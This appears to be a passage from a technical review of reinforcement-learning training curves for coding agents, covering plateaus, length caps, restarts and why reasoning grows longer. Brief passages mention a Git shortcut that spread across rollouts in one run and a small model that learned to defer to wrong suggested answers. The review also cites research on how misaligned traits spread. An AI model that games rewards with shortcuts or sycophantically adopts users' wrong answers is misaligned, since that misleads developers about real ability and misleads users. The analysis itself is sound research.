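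If a benchmark had equal numbers of tasks at these four starting points, its curve would rise in four steps, each after roughly ten times as much training as the last. If the starting points were spread evenly across the range, the steps would merge, and the average would rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training. This is the log-linear curve that Cheng and colleagues fitted to their runs. Each task would still have its own plateau and jump. Schaul and colleagues point out that averaging several training runs also smooths the curve, so they advise looking for plateaus in individual runs.

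Each task on SWE-bench Verified counts for 0.2 points. To gain ten points suddenly, a model has to start solving about 50 more tasks at around the same time, which needs a common cause. The model may have learned a skill they all require, such as writing commands in a form the harness can read. It may have found a shortcut that works on all of them, like the Git command that spread to 99% of rollouts in one Arctic-SWE run. Or the developer may have changed the test conditions.

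### A sudden rise on coding puzzles

The clearest published jumps come from coding problems that researchers designed to require the same skill. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark made up of families of similar problems. Some families are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language with new syntax and wrote new puzzles for it, so that no model could have seen the solutions before.

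In the puzzle family the team studied most closely, the program must accept any robot whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Before training, the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.02%, given the 12,800 total attempts. The team then trained the model on 742 other puzzles from the same family, with 16 rollouts on each of 48 puzzles per step.

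Training that rewarded only programs that passed every test made no progress, as the formula predicts when the chance of success is at or near zero. The team then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while the share of programs that passed every test stayed below 0.01%.

The team started with partial credit, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model fully solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, so it had very few successes to learn from. At a solve rate of 0.1%, a step of 768 rollouts would contain fewer than one success on average. The solve rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The puzzles could improve together because they all need the same strategy, so learning it on a few of them helps with the rest.

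Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the usual, original sense of the word: a model reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples and only much later does well on new ones. In DELTA, the training reward itself stayed near zero before the jump. Comparing training and test accuracy, as a developer would to look for grokking in the original sense, would not reveal this kind of plateau.

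The team also found that putting up to three recent successful solutions back into a puzzle's group made the rise begin earlier, but the model then took longer to converge. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the rise begin earlier but made training less stable.

Practice on easier families helped only if they required a skill related to the target family. The model mastered the target family after practising on puzzles about matching patterns, but levelled off at a low solve rate after practising on puzzles of similar difficulty that treat the colours as digits of a number. A developer who adds "medium" tasks to help a model reach the hard ones may therefore see no benefit if those tasks don't require a related skill.

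Some flat curves never rise. On a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit improved a little and then levelled off, and the model never fully solved a puzzle. The flat part of a solve-rate curve looks the same whether the solve rate will rise sharply at step 450 or stay flat.

A similar jump occurred without partial credit when the model was trained on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training set had 6,000 problems from six families, and the reward was all-or-nothing from the start. The base model could already solve some of these problems. After a long stretch near zero, the model's solve rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200.

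Both experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce a jump, but they use short programs that share a method. Bug fixes in different repositories have much less in common, so scores on a mixed software benchmark should jump less often. Sun and colleagues warn that averages over mixed problems hide what happens to the hardest ones, and recommend tracking those separately.

### An early sign from many attempts

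Making many attempts at each task can reveal progress before the single-attempt solve rate (pass@1) moves. A task with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt adds almost nothing to pass@1, but it has a 64% chance of being solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, measured pass@1 and pass@1024 while training a trillion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe a "discovery" phase, in which the model begins to solve problems it had not solved before, followed by a "sharpening" phase, in which it solves them more reliably. This fits the single-task formula, since a model has to solve a task occasionally before it can solve it reliably.

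The two phases call for caution because a flat pass@1024 may only mean that the test has few unsolved problems left. During training, the team also doubled the length cap every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, and switched to harder problems after step 2,800, so the curves reflect these changes as well as the model's progress.

Software developers rarely have enough compute for this measurement. Making 1,024 attempts at each of the 500 Verified tasks would take 512,000 rollouts, five times as many as the training run of DeepSWE-Preview. They can instead record which training tasks have just been solved for the first time, which takes less compute. A growing number of first successes is a better reason to continue a flat run than the solve rate.

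Training can also put more weight on rare successes, but this makes it less stable. Tang and colleagues compared GRPO with two variants that push unlikely tokens harder, using a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model. Both variants reduced the share of groups with no success much faster than GRPO did, and their reward also rose faster. But the fastest-learning variant was also the most prone to entropy collapse, while plain GRPO was the slowest and most stable of the three.

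### Hints for failing tasks

If a shortage of successes causes the plateau, helping the model succeed more often should shorten it. Under the plain policy gradient, raising a task's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% saves about 900 of the 1,000 units needed to reach 10%. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this approach on software tasks by giving the model hints.

The model first attempted 817 training tasks without help. When it failed, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a hint after seeing the issue, the gold patch and the error from the failed attempt. The hint suggested a plan, explained what had gone wrong and named the files to change. The model then tried again with the hint. Across the 817 tasks, the average number of successful rollouts was 138 (16.9%) without hints and 165 (20.3%) with them.

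The team paired successful attempts with failed ones at the same task and trained the model to prefer the successes. The model got no hints at test time.

| Version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Solve rate on Verified |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% |
| Trained only to imitate successful attempts | 20.8% |
| Full training without hints | 19.8% |
| Full training with hints | 22.4% |

Hints account for only 2.6 points of the 13-point rise from 9.4% to 22.4%. With 500 tasks and no pairing by task, a 2.6-point difference is about one standard error. The gap was wider at 32 attempts per task, where the model solved 38.4% when trained with hints and 34.2% when trained without them. This is consistent with hints helping the model solve tasks it otherwise never would, but the evidence is weak.

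The experiment also can't show a sudden rise, because it was a single round of training on attempts collected in advance. Some of the successful attempts came from Claude rather than from the model being trained, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

Hints can even hurt performance. When the team trained the model purely by imitation, including hinted attempts in the training data lowered its score from 20.8% to 16.8%. Da and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted too closely to prompts that contain a hint. A first success shortens the plateau only if the model can later repeat it without help.

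### Lifting the length cap

A higher cap on rollout length can raise the solve rate without any learning. Suppose the cap cuts off 20% of rollouts, which all count as failures, and 60% of those would have succeeded with more room. Removing the cap immediately adds 12 percentage points to the solve rate (0.20 × 0.60). A developer can estimate the share that would have succeeded by letting a sample of the cut-off rollouts continue.

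The same change adds just two points if only a tenth of the cut-off rollouts would have succeeded. Tang and colleagues compared caps of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on their smaller model. The higher cap nearly doubled the average response length but improved the reward only marginally.

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported an example involving R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses to the training problems also grew steadily longer. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the cap on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The paper attributes both jumps to the higher cap.

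Changing the cap did not change the model's weights. If DeepSeek also applied the new cap to the AIME tests, some of the jump in accuracy came from the cap rather than from further training. But the model then trained for another 2,200 steps in which long solutions could earn a reward for the first time, so it may also have improved. The curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Scoring two checkpoints under both caps would do so. These figures are imaginary.

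| Checkpoint | Old cap | New cap |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of the change | 50% | 62% |
| 100 steps later | 51% | 66% |

The published curve would rise from 50% to 66%. Twelve of those 16 points come from raising the cap, since the first checkpoint gains them with no further training. The other four come from the next 100 training steps, almost entirely on attempts too long for the old cap.

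Training runs on software tasks have the same problem. In the second stage of the Nebius run, Golubev and colleagues changed the limits and the pool of tasks at the same time, so the later rise had at least three possible causes: further training, higher limits and a better selection of tasks.

### Collapses, repairs and restarts

A curve can also rise again because the developer has fixed a problem in the training. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarizes a talk by Cognition's research lead, describes training runs for the company's coding model SWE-1.6 that went well for perhaps 200 steps and then collapsed. The team looked for the cause, changed the algorithm and restarted. Each new run followed almost exactly the same path up to the point of the old collapse and then continued, first to about 300 steps and later further.

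The repeated path suggests that the repairs did not affect early learning but removed a fault that only mattered later. As in the stress test on 160 tasks, the algorithm, rather than the model, had limited the first run.

Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a direct comparison on their smaller model. Without a correction for the mismatch in token probabilities that Liu and colleagues also ran into, the reward crashed within about 800 steps. A partial correction delayed the crash until about step 2,700, and a fuller one kept the run stable throughout.

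Developers who restart a run after it collapses may publish only the parts that worked, joined into a single curve. This makes training look more dependable than it was and understates how much training was done. If one run collapses at step 200, a second at step 300, and a third starts from the beginning and reaches step 500, the curve shows only 500 of the 1,000 steps the developer ran.

The points where a restarted run joins the earlier curve are the most misleading, because developers rarely restart without changing something. A higher length cap, easier tasks or different sampling settings can make the curve jump there even though the weights are identical. If a fix makes learning faster, the curve bends upwards from that point, and a reader may think the model has suddenly discovered a new skill.

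It isn't clear that Cognition's chart has this problem. According to ZenML, SWE-1.6 rose from 52% to 68% on Cognition's internal tasks in a single run. But that run came after several failures, and other things had changed since Cognition's earlier models. In its preview of SWE-1.6, Cognition credits the continued gains from longer training to a more stable algorithm, many more training environments and better data, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

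The training changed again between the preview and the final release, when Cognition added a length penalty. In the company's comparison, the solve rate was similar with and without the penalty, but the number of turns stayed flat with it. A chart that joined the two versions would show the number of turns rising and then abruptly leveling off, and readers could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to work efficiently on its own. Marking each restart and change of settings on the chart, and leaving the abandoned stretches visible, would prevent that mistake.

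## How the length of reasoning changes during training

Developers often plot the length of the model's reasoning alongside the solve rate. In a rollout of many turns, "longer reasoning" can refer to several quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

### Four measures

Thinking tokens are the tokens a model writes as reasoning before it acts or answers. Suppose a model takes n turns in a rollout and writes, on average, r thinking tokens and a other tokens per turn. The other tokens are mostly commands and code. Then

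thinking tokens per rollout = n × r

reasoning share = r / (r + a)

When a model answers a mathematics problem in a single response, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, thinking per turn equals thinking per rollout. In a software task, one can rise while the other falls, as in this hypothetical model.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 20 | 40 |
| Thinking tokens per turn | 300 | 200 |
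| Other tokens per turn | 200 | 200 |
| Thinking tokens per rollout | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Reasoning share | 60% | 50% |

The model's reasoning is a third shorter per turn but a third longer per task, so a developer could truthfully report that it had become longer, shorter, or a smaller part of the model's work, depending on the measure.

The size of a turn also depends on the harness. In *Maco-RL*, the bug-repair harness allows one command per turn, while the terminal-task harness accepts a batch of commands. This is probably one reason the same model started with 47 turns of about 535 tokens on bug repair and 15 turns of about 1,053 tokens on terminal tasks. Some models also learn to combine commands. According to ZenML, Cognition trained an earlier file-search model to make up to eight tool calls at once, and the number of calls per turn grew along with the reward. Eight searches could therefore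 take eight turns early in a run and one turn later.

Many training charts report length only as "response length", which may include text the model didn't write. In the bug-repair part of the Maco-RL run, the model wrote about 25,000 tokens per rollout at the start (46.6 turns times 535 tokens), but the logged response length was 54,800. Most of the difference is presumably tool output. When tool output is counted, printing a long file increases response length even if the model doesn't reason any longer.

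### SWE-1.6

As SWE-1.6 improved from 52% to 68% on Cognition's internal tasks, its reasoning got longer. The model's average thinking tokens rose from 4,000 to around 8,000 in the same run, according to ZenML's summary of a talk by Silas Alberti, Cognition's research lead.

These numbers may be wrong, because the summary they come from appears to contain transcription errors. It calls the model "Sweep" and says SWE-1.7 is based on a Qwen model, but Cognition says it trained SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7.

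The summary also doesn't specify whether the 4,000 and 8,000 tokens are per turn or per rollout. Per rollout seems more likely, because 8,000 thinking tokens in each of 50 turns would total 400,000, about three times the limit in the Arctic-SWE runs. A total of 8,000 over 50 turns would average 160 per turn, which is brief but plausible. If the counts are per rollout, the model may not have thought any longer per turn, since going from 40 turns to 80 with 100 thinking tokens in each would also double the total from 4,000 to 8,000.

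If the figures are per rollout and both averages come from the same tasks, the model used about 7,700 thinking tokens per solved task at the start (4,000 / 0.52) and 11,800 at the end (8,000 / 0.68), so thinking grew faster than the number of solved tasks.

Cognition's post on the preview of SWE-1.6 gives no length figures, but it reports that the model learned to think harder and take more turns on hard problems from SWE-bench Pro. When employees used the model for their own work, though, they saw it overthink, reason in loops and verify its work excessively. It sometimes made tool calls one after another that it could have made in parallel, so it took more turns to do the same work.

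A solve rate doesn't measure how the added length affects the user. The preview model tended to use terminal commands instead of the search tools it had been given, and a user who has to approve every command might be interrupted every 10 to 20 seconds during a very long task. Cognition treated part of the growth in length as a defect and added the length penalty before the final release.

### One model on four kinds of task

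*Maco-RL* has the most detailed measurements. The team trained Qwen3.8-27B for 200 steps on four kinds of task: bug repair, terminal work, office tasks such as managing email and calendars, and CodeWorld, in which the model builds a feature across several files from a written specification. Every update included eight tasks of each kind. Each cell below gives the average over the first 20 steps, then the average over steps 180 to 200.

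| Task | Turns | Tokens written per turn | Thinking tokens per turn | Reasoning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 46.6 → 62.3 | 535 → 661 | 343 → 492 | 64.6% → 74.4% |
| CodeWorld | 77.4 → 110.7 | 514 → 333 | 338 → 181 | 64.5% → 53.3% |
| Terminal work | 14.9 → 16.1 | 1,053 → 1,364 | rose | rose |
| Office tasks | 6.7 → 8.4 | 1,126 → 1,037 | fell slightly | fell slightly |

On bug repair, thinking tokens per rollout rose from about 16,000 at the start of training to 31,000 at the end, calculated by multiplying turns by thinking tokens per turn. On CodeWorld, they fell from about 26,000 to 20,000, although the model took 43% more turns. These totals are approximate because rollouts with many turns may have shorter turns than average. On the office tasks, the model behaved like the imaginary one above. It wrote 8% less per turn but took a quarter more turns, so its total output per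 task rose from about 7,500 tokens to 8,700.

Bug repair and CodeWorld used the same weights, harness and limits, and the model started with nearly the same thinking per turn and reasoning share on both. Its other output per turn changed little, from about 190 tokens to 170 on bug repair and from 176 to 152 on CodeWorld, so almost all of the divergence between the two was in the thinking. Because so much else was equal, something about the tasks must have caused the divergence.

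One possible explanation is the length cap. Each rollout had a response budget of about 98,000 tokens, and a rollout that exceeded a limit kept only 80% of the reward its patch had earned. CodeWorld rollouts already averaged 84,900 tokens at the start, compared with 54,800 for bug repair. If the budget counts tool output, as the logged response length appears to, the model could add few turns on CodeWorld without making them shorter. The team describes the change as "more fine-grained task execution", which is compatible with this explanation.

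Reasoning on bug repair may have grown longer partly because the task mix changed. The team's sampling method favours tasks that the model has recently solved about a quarter of the time, so training moves towards harder tasks as the model improves. If easy bugs took 10,000 thinking tokens and hard ones 30,000, increasing the share of hard bugs from half to three-quarters would raise the average from 20,000 to 25,000 even if the weights stayed the same.

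The team also compared single attempts at the same benchmark task from early and late in training. In one comparison, the model had to make a file reader in the astronomy library Astropy accept commands in lower case. At step 20, the model changed one search pattern, ran the existing tests and stopped after 10 turns. It missed a second place where the reader expects capitals, and a hidden test failed. At step 180, it took 32 turns, wrote 453 tokens per turn instead of 258, corrected the other places too and tried edge cases such as a lower-case "no". All nine tests passed. In the feature-building example, the late attempt also succeeded and took more turns (106 instead of 81), but it wrote less text in total. The team chose pairs in which the early attempt failed and the late one succeeded, so they illustrate the change in behaviour but can't show how often it happens.

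The final benchmark scores don't measure the effect of longer thinking either, because the team trained the model with thinking mode on but tested it with thinking mode off. In this mode, the model reasons at length before it replies. The score on SWE-bench Verified, measured without thinking mode, rose from 70.2% to 79.0%.

### One model in different harnesses

*LEGO-RL* trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in three harnesses, using the same 2,699 tasks and the same context budget for 126 steps. Response length rose in all three. It roughly doubled in OpenHands SDK, from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, but grew by only about a quarter in Claude Code, from 41,000 to 51,000. Despite this difference, scores on Verified improved about equally, by 6.4 and 5.8 points at their peaks.

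In OpenHands SDK, rollouts grew longer mostly because they took more turns. Turns per rollout rose by 78%, from 46.6 to 83.1, while tokens per turn rose by only 17%. Turns also rose on the fixed validation tasks, from 69.9 to 106.7 in OpenHands SDK and from 63.6 to 76.9 in Claude Code, so a change in the task mix can't explain the increase.

The team measured reasoning share on 120 of those fixed tasks at every validation. It counted characters instead of tokens and treated everything outside a tool call as reasoning, so code inside an edit counted as action.

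| Harness | Reasoning share at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Claude Code | 0.18 | 0.39 |

These levels can't be compared with the 64.6% and 74.4% in the Maco-RL run. The LEGO-RL team estimates that a different definition, based on visible prose, would roughly double every level in the table. Only the direction of change can be compared between the two projects.

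The team also tested whether the model had learned to reason more on hard tasks, dividing the training tasks into three groups by how many of eight rollouts succeeded. Early in training, the share of reasoning, as opposed to action, was lowest on hard tasks. It also rose the most on those tasks, and by the last epoch all three groups had nearly the same share. This is consistent with Cognition's observation that SWE-1.6 thinks longer on hard problems, because two rollouts with the same share of reasoning can differ greatly in length.

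*LEGO-RL* does not infer a cause from these results. The two harnesses ended at the same share, which suggests a change in the model, but the runs also had the same reward, tasks and starting weights, any of which might produce the pattern. The grouping by difficulty does not show that reasoning led to success either, because it is based on the rollouts' outcomes. Testing whether reasoning led to success would require changing its length directly.

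### What the extra turns contain

The transcripts from OpenHands SDK suggest how the model used its longer rollouts. The team compared 420 rollouts from the beginning of training with 420 from the end. The model reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of the later rollouts, up from 73.6%, and ran the test suite in 93.6%, up from 85.0%. It looked at an average of 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5.

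Some of the extra length was wasted. On the 500 validation tasks, attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 32 to 15, but attempts that used up their budget repeating themselves without progress rose from 8 to 27. The second count is less reliable because it was inferred from repetition using a simple rule, but it matches the loops Cognition's employees noticed in SWE-1.6.

A failed run in LEGO-RL shows that a single measure can be misleading. In this separate experiment, the reward for an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, collapsed within 29 training steps.

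| | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per rollout | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Tokens per rollout | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Tokens per turn | 650 | 2,397 |

Late in training, the model had stopped acting. In a typical rollout, it wrote its shell commands in its prose, where the harness couldn't execute them, and the rollout ended after a single turn. Tokens per turn rose almost fourfold, which on its own would look as if the model had learned to think longer before acting.

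### A model that starts without reasoning

Both Qwen models could already reason at length before these runs began, but the model described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* had to learn this during reinforcement learning. The company started from a checkpoint that had not been trained on any examples of written-out reasoning. It capped responses at 8,000 tokens at first and doubled the cap in stages to 128,000.

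It also subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

penalty = 0.25 × pass rate on the problem × (response length / length cap)

Microsoft AI trained on problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%. A response that fills half the token cap loses 0.10 of reward on a problem with an 80% pass rate, but only about 0.01 on one with a 10% pass rate. Doubling the cap halves the length penalty for a response of the same length, and the company removed the penalty at the 128,000-token stage.

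As training went on, it therefore allowed longer responses and rewarded short ones less. If the average length rose in steps with the cap on response length, the schedule would explain part of the rise. Microsoft AI's chart of its science and mathematics run shows the cap at each stage beneath the scores, but the cap is an upper limit, so the chart doesn't show how much the model wrote.

In excerpts from the software run, early checkpoints listed their changes and declared the work complete, while later ones ran the unit tests and read more of the repository before editing. But early reasoning wasn't always short. In one early attempt at adding a function to the mapping library Leaflet, the model spent five messages in a row working out whether a file used tabs or spaces.

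### What is regular and what varies

The most consistent change is an increase in the number of turns. In the Maco-RL run, turns rose by between 8% and 43% on all four kinds of task. In the two LEGO-RL harnesses, they rose by 53% and 21% on the fixed validation tasks. Cognition also reports an increase for SWE-1.6. This evidence is limited because the four Maco-RL task types share one training run and all the measured increases come from two Qwen models. The growth can also stop. A penalty stopped it in the final version of SWE-1.6, and a collapse stopped it in the failed LEGO-RL experiment.

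Thinking per turn rose on some tasks and fell on others. In the same model over the same period, it rose by 43% on bug repair and fell by 46% on CodeWorld. Reasoning share moved in the same direction as thinking per turn, rising on bug repair and terminal work and falling on the other two. Total thinking per rollout roughly doubled on bug repair. The same factor was reported for SWE-1.6, but two runs with different measurements are too few to establish a typical value.

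The comparison of bug repair with CodeWorld, which used the same harness and weights, is good evidence that the task affects the length of reasoning. The evidence for the harness comes from only one run in each, but reasoning length doubled in one and grew by 24% in the other, which is a large gap to attribute to chance. The effect of the starting model is the least understood of the three. Microsoft AI's model did not habitually reason at the start of training and the Qwen models did, but they also differed in tasks, caps and penalties. None of these projects measured reasoning length in two different starting models trained under otherwise identical conditions.

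## Whether training favours longer reasoning because it helps

In training on bug repair, turns and reasoning tended to grow along with the solve rate. The natural explanation is that longer reasoning finds more fixes, so training rewards it. Written out, that explanation makes four claims:

1. Reasoning gets longer during training.
2. Among attempts at the same task, the longer ones succeed more often.
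3. The update makes those longer attempts more likely, so the average length grows.
4. Forcing the model to reason for longer or shorter, with nothing else changed, raises or lowers its success.

The first claim held for bug repair in the Maco-RL, LEGO-RL and SWE-1.6 runs, but not for every kind of task. The second and third claims could explain the growth. Only the fourth is about whether length itself helps, and it can be false even if the other three are true.

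### How an update selects for length

Suppose a model makes four rollouts on one task, and only the two longest pass. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. To simplify, suppose also that each rollout is a single choice with a 25% probability, and that the update changes that probability by a tenth in the direction of the advantage.

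| Length in tokens | Result | Advantage | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Fails | −1 | 22.5% |
| 3,000 | Fails | −1 | 22.5% |
| 5,000 | Passes | +1 | 27.5% |
| 6,000 | Passes | +1 | 27.5% |

The average length rises from 4,000 tokens to 4,150, even though the reward doesn't depend on length. The rise depends on the covariance of length and advantage, which is the average of (length − mean length) × advantage. Here the covariance is 1,500 tokens, and the rise is a tenth of that.

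For a reward of 0 or 1, the covariance of length with reward has a simple form:

covariance = p(1 − p) × (mean length of successes − mean length of failures)

where p is the share of rollouts that pass. So the direction depends only on whether successes are longer than failures on average.

Comparing rollouts from different tasks can give the opposite sign, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. This can happen with one easy task and one hard one, with four rollouts each.

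| Task | Lengths of successes | Lengths of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Hard | 9,000 | 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000 |

On both tasks the successes are longer than the failures. Across all eight rollouts, however, the successes average 4,000 tokens and the failures 5,500, so a developer who plotted them together would conclude that longer rollouts do worse. GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same task, so it would push length up on both. A developer can check for this effect using the existing training log. For each group that contains both successes and failures, they can subtract the mean length of the failures from that of the successes.

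### Length as a passenger

Evolutionary biologists use the same calculation, under the name of the Price equation, to predict how a trait spreads through a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Let ω be the probability of a particular response after an update, divided by its probability before. For any measurable trait of a response,

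change in the average trait = covariance of ω and the trait + average of (ω × change in the trait's score)

The last term matters for traits such as patterns of activity inside the model, where the same response can get a different score after an update. For length the term is zero, because a 5,000-token rollout has 5,000 tokens whichever checkpoint generated it. On a fixed set of tasks, any growth in average length therefore equals the covariance of length with ω. This makes the third claim true almost by definition, because average length can only grow if longer rollouts gain probability, but it doesn't explain why they gain it.

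Training could favour longer reasoning even if length contributes nothing. Soubki and colleagues built a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They marked some actions with a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Under the same reward function, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

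The team also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer that someone had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model learned to agree with them, and it then followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. A model could likewise learn to reason at length because it helps on hard training tasks, then do so wastefully on a user's simple request.

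Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively, and the framework is meant to give them quantities to compare and test. Apollo reports verifying it on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines. The paper is motivated by finding out what makes misaligned traits spread, so applying the framework to reasoning length would be separate work.

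Training may lengthen responses only because length correlates with something else that is rewarded. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studies training in which a second model scores the responses, and approximates the change in any feature by its covariance with that score. If the scoring model favours formatting, longer responses may score higher because they contain more of it.

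In software, the counterpart might be running the tests. A rollout that reruns them after an edit takes more turns, and LEGO-RL's model did this more often late in training. If the test runs catch mistakes, training favours them and rollouts get longer as a result. Adding a thousand thinking tokens would then not raise the solve rate, while a tight limit on turns would lower it by leaving no room for tests. So whether length helps may depend on whether it comes from thinking tokens or from turns.

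### Dividing the loss by length

The main rival explanation is that a detail of the training formula makes answers longer. It comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues, who are not the Arctic-SWE team. In the original form of GRPO, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is averaged over the tokens of each response before it is averaged over the group. The push on each token is then

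push per token = advantage / length of the response

With the same advantage, each token of a wrong 4,000-token answer gets a quarter of the penalty given to each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer. Dividing by length also reinforces each token of a short correct answer more than each token of a long one. Wrong answers should therefore get longer and correct ones shorter. In the simplified model above, the two effects cancel if length is unrelated to success, but otherwise the division can turn a fall in length into a rise.

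This example uses a group with one short failure, one very long failure and two successes of intermediate length. The pushes with division are per 1,000 tokens, and the step size is again a tenth.

| Length in tokens | Result | Push without division | Probability after | Push with division | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Fails | −1 | 22.5% | −1 | 22.9% |
| 4,000 | Passes | +1 | 27.5% | +0.25 | 26.0% |
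| 4,000 | Passes | +1 | 27.5% | +0.25 | 26.0% |
| 10,000 | Fails | −1 | 22.5% | −0.1 | 25.1% |

The average length starts at 4,750 tokens. Without division it falls to 4,675, because the failures are longer on average than the successes. With division it rises to about 4,820, and the 10,000-token failure becomes slightly more likely, because its penalty is tiny and it gains some of the probability that the short failure loses.

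Zichen Liu's team tested the explanation on mathematics problems by removing the division by response length. With the original formula, answers kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Without the division, wrong answers were much shorter and benchmark scores were about as good, so some of the growth in length had contributed nothing to accuracy. The team also removed the division by the standard deviation, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the first change. But dividing by the standard deviation scales every response in a group by the same factor, so it can't by itself favour a long failure over a short one.

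Some training runs on software tasks never had this bias. In Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues divide the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch, so that every token counts equally. They argue that averaging within each rollout first would give a 5-turn rollout as much weight as a 100-turn one, and so neglect the long rollouts, where most of the interesting behaviour happens. If rollouts still get longer under a loss like this, dividing by each rollout's length can't be the reason.

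The same may be true of Cognition's models. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes a length-weighted reward baseline that the company has used since SWE-1.6 to stabilise training. The baseline is subtracted from each reward to get the advantage. For the rollouts of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens in the earlier example, the ordinary baseline is 0.5. If the weights are simply the token counts, the weighted baseline is 11,000/16,000, or 0.69. Each token in a success then has an advantage of 0.31 and each token in a failure has one of −0.69, so the advantages sum to zero over the 11,000 successful tokens and 5,000 failed ones. They would not sum to zero if the loss also divided by length. This suggests that Cognition doesn't divide by length, in which case the doubling of SWE-1.6's reasoning needs another explanation.

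### Wrong answers run longer

The second claim fails its most direct test in mathematics. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 answers to each problem from two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already had a lot of reinforcement learning. Longer answers were less often correct across the whole set. The same was true among answers to the same problem, which differences in problem difficulty can't explain.

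The team proposes that an early mistake makes an answer both long and wrong. To test this, they cut wrong answers off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, let the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with that of a fresh start on the same problem. For most of the wrong answers, keeping only the first 20% lowered accuracy substantially, and later cuts lowered it further. The extra length is therefore mostly a result of the early mistake rather than the cause of the wrong answer. Length caps can strengthen the link between length and failure in any training run, because the attempts they cut off are among the longest and normally count as failures.

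If failures are longer than successes on the same problem, the update should make answers shorter, yet mathematics training often makes them longer. The division by length is one possible explanation, as the group with the 10,000-token failure shows. Another is that the relationship between length and success may change during training. Wang and colleagues tested both models after post-training, and longer answers may have been more successful at an earlier stage.

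The team also tried to make better use of long answers by training models to abandon a bad start. A model could finish its answer, for a reward of 1 or 0, or choose to start again. Starting again earned the estimated chance of success from a fresh start:

reward for restarting = c × (1 − s^R) / (1 − s)

where c is the share of other attempts that end correctly, s is the share that choose to restart, and R is the number of restarts allowed. If c is 0.4, s is 0.2 and R is 2, restarting earns 0.48. A model that would succeed only 20% of the time from its present position does better to restart, and one that would succeed 70% of the time does better to carry on.

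Training raised the frequency of restarts from 0.5% to over 30%. The models also gained more accuracy than they did with DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, for the same training compute. Extra tokens helped when the model used them to try a new approach, so they were more useful than the negative correlation alone would suggest.

### Thinking for longer on purpose

Testing the fourth claim requires an experiment that controls how long the model reasons. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter model. They cut its reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, or prolonged it by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped. Prolonging the reasoning raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%. The weights stayed the same, so the gain came from the intervention. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems,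 so the gain amounts to about two more problems solved.

A change to training can also make reasoning both longer and more accurate. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* describes FIPO, which replaces GRPO's uniform advantage with one that varies from token to token. For each token, FIPO measures how far the probabilities of all later tokens have shifted, counting nearby tokens more, and uses this to give more credit or blame to tokens that influence what follows.

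The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with FIPO and with DAPO on the same data.

| | DAPO | FIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning length | about 4,000 tokens | over 10,000 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 50% | 56% |
| AIME 2025 | 38% | 43% |

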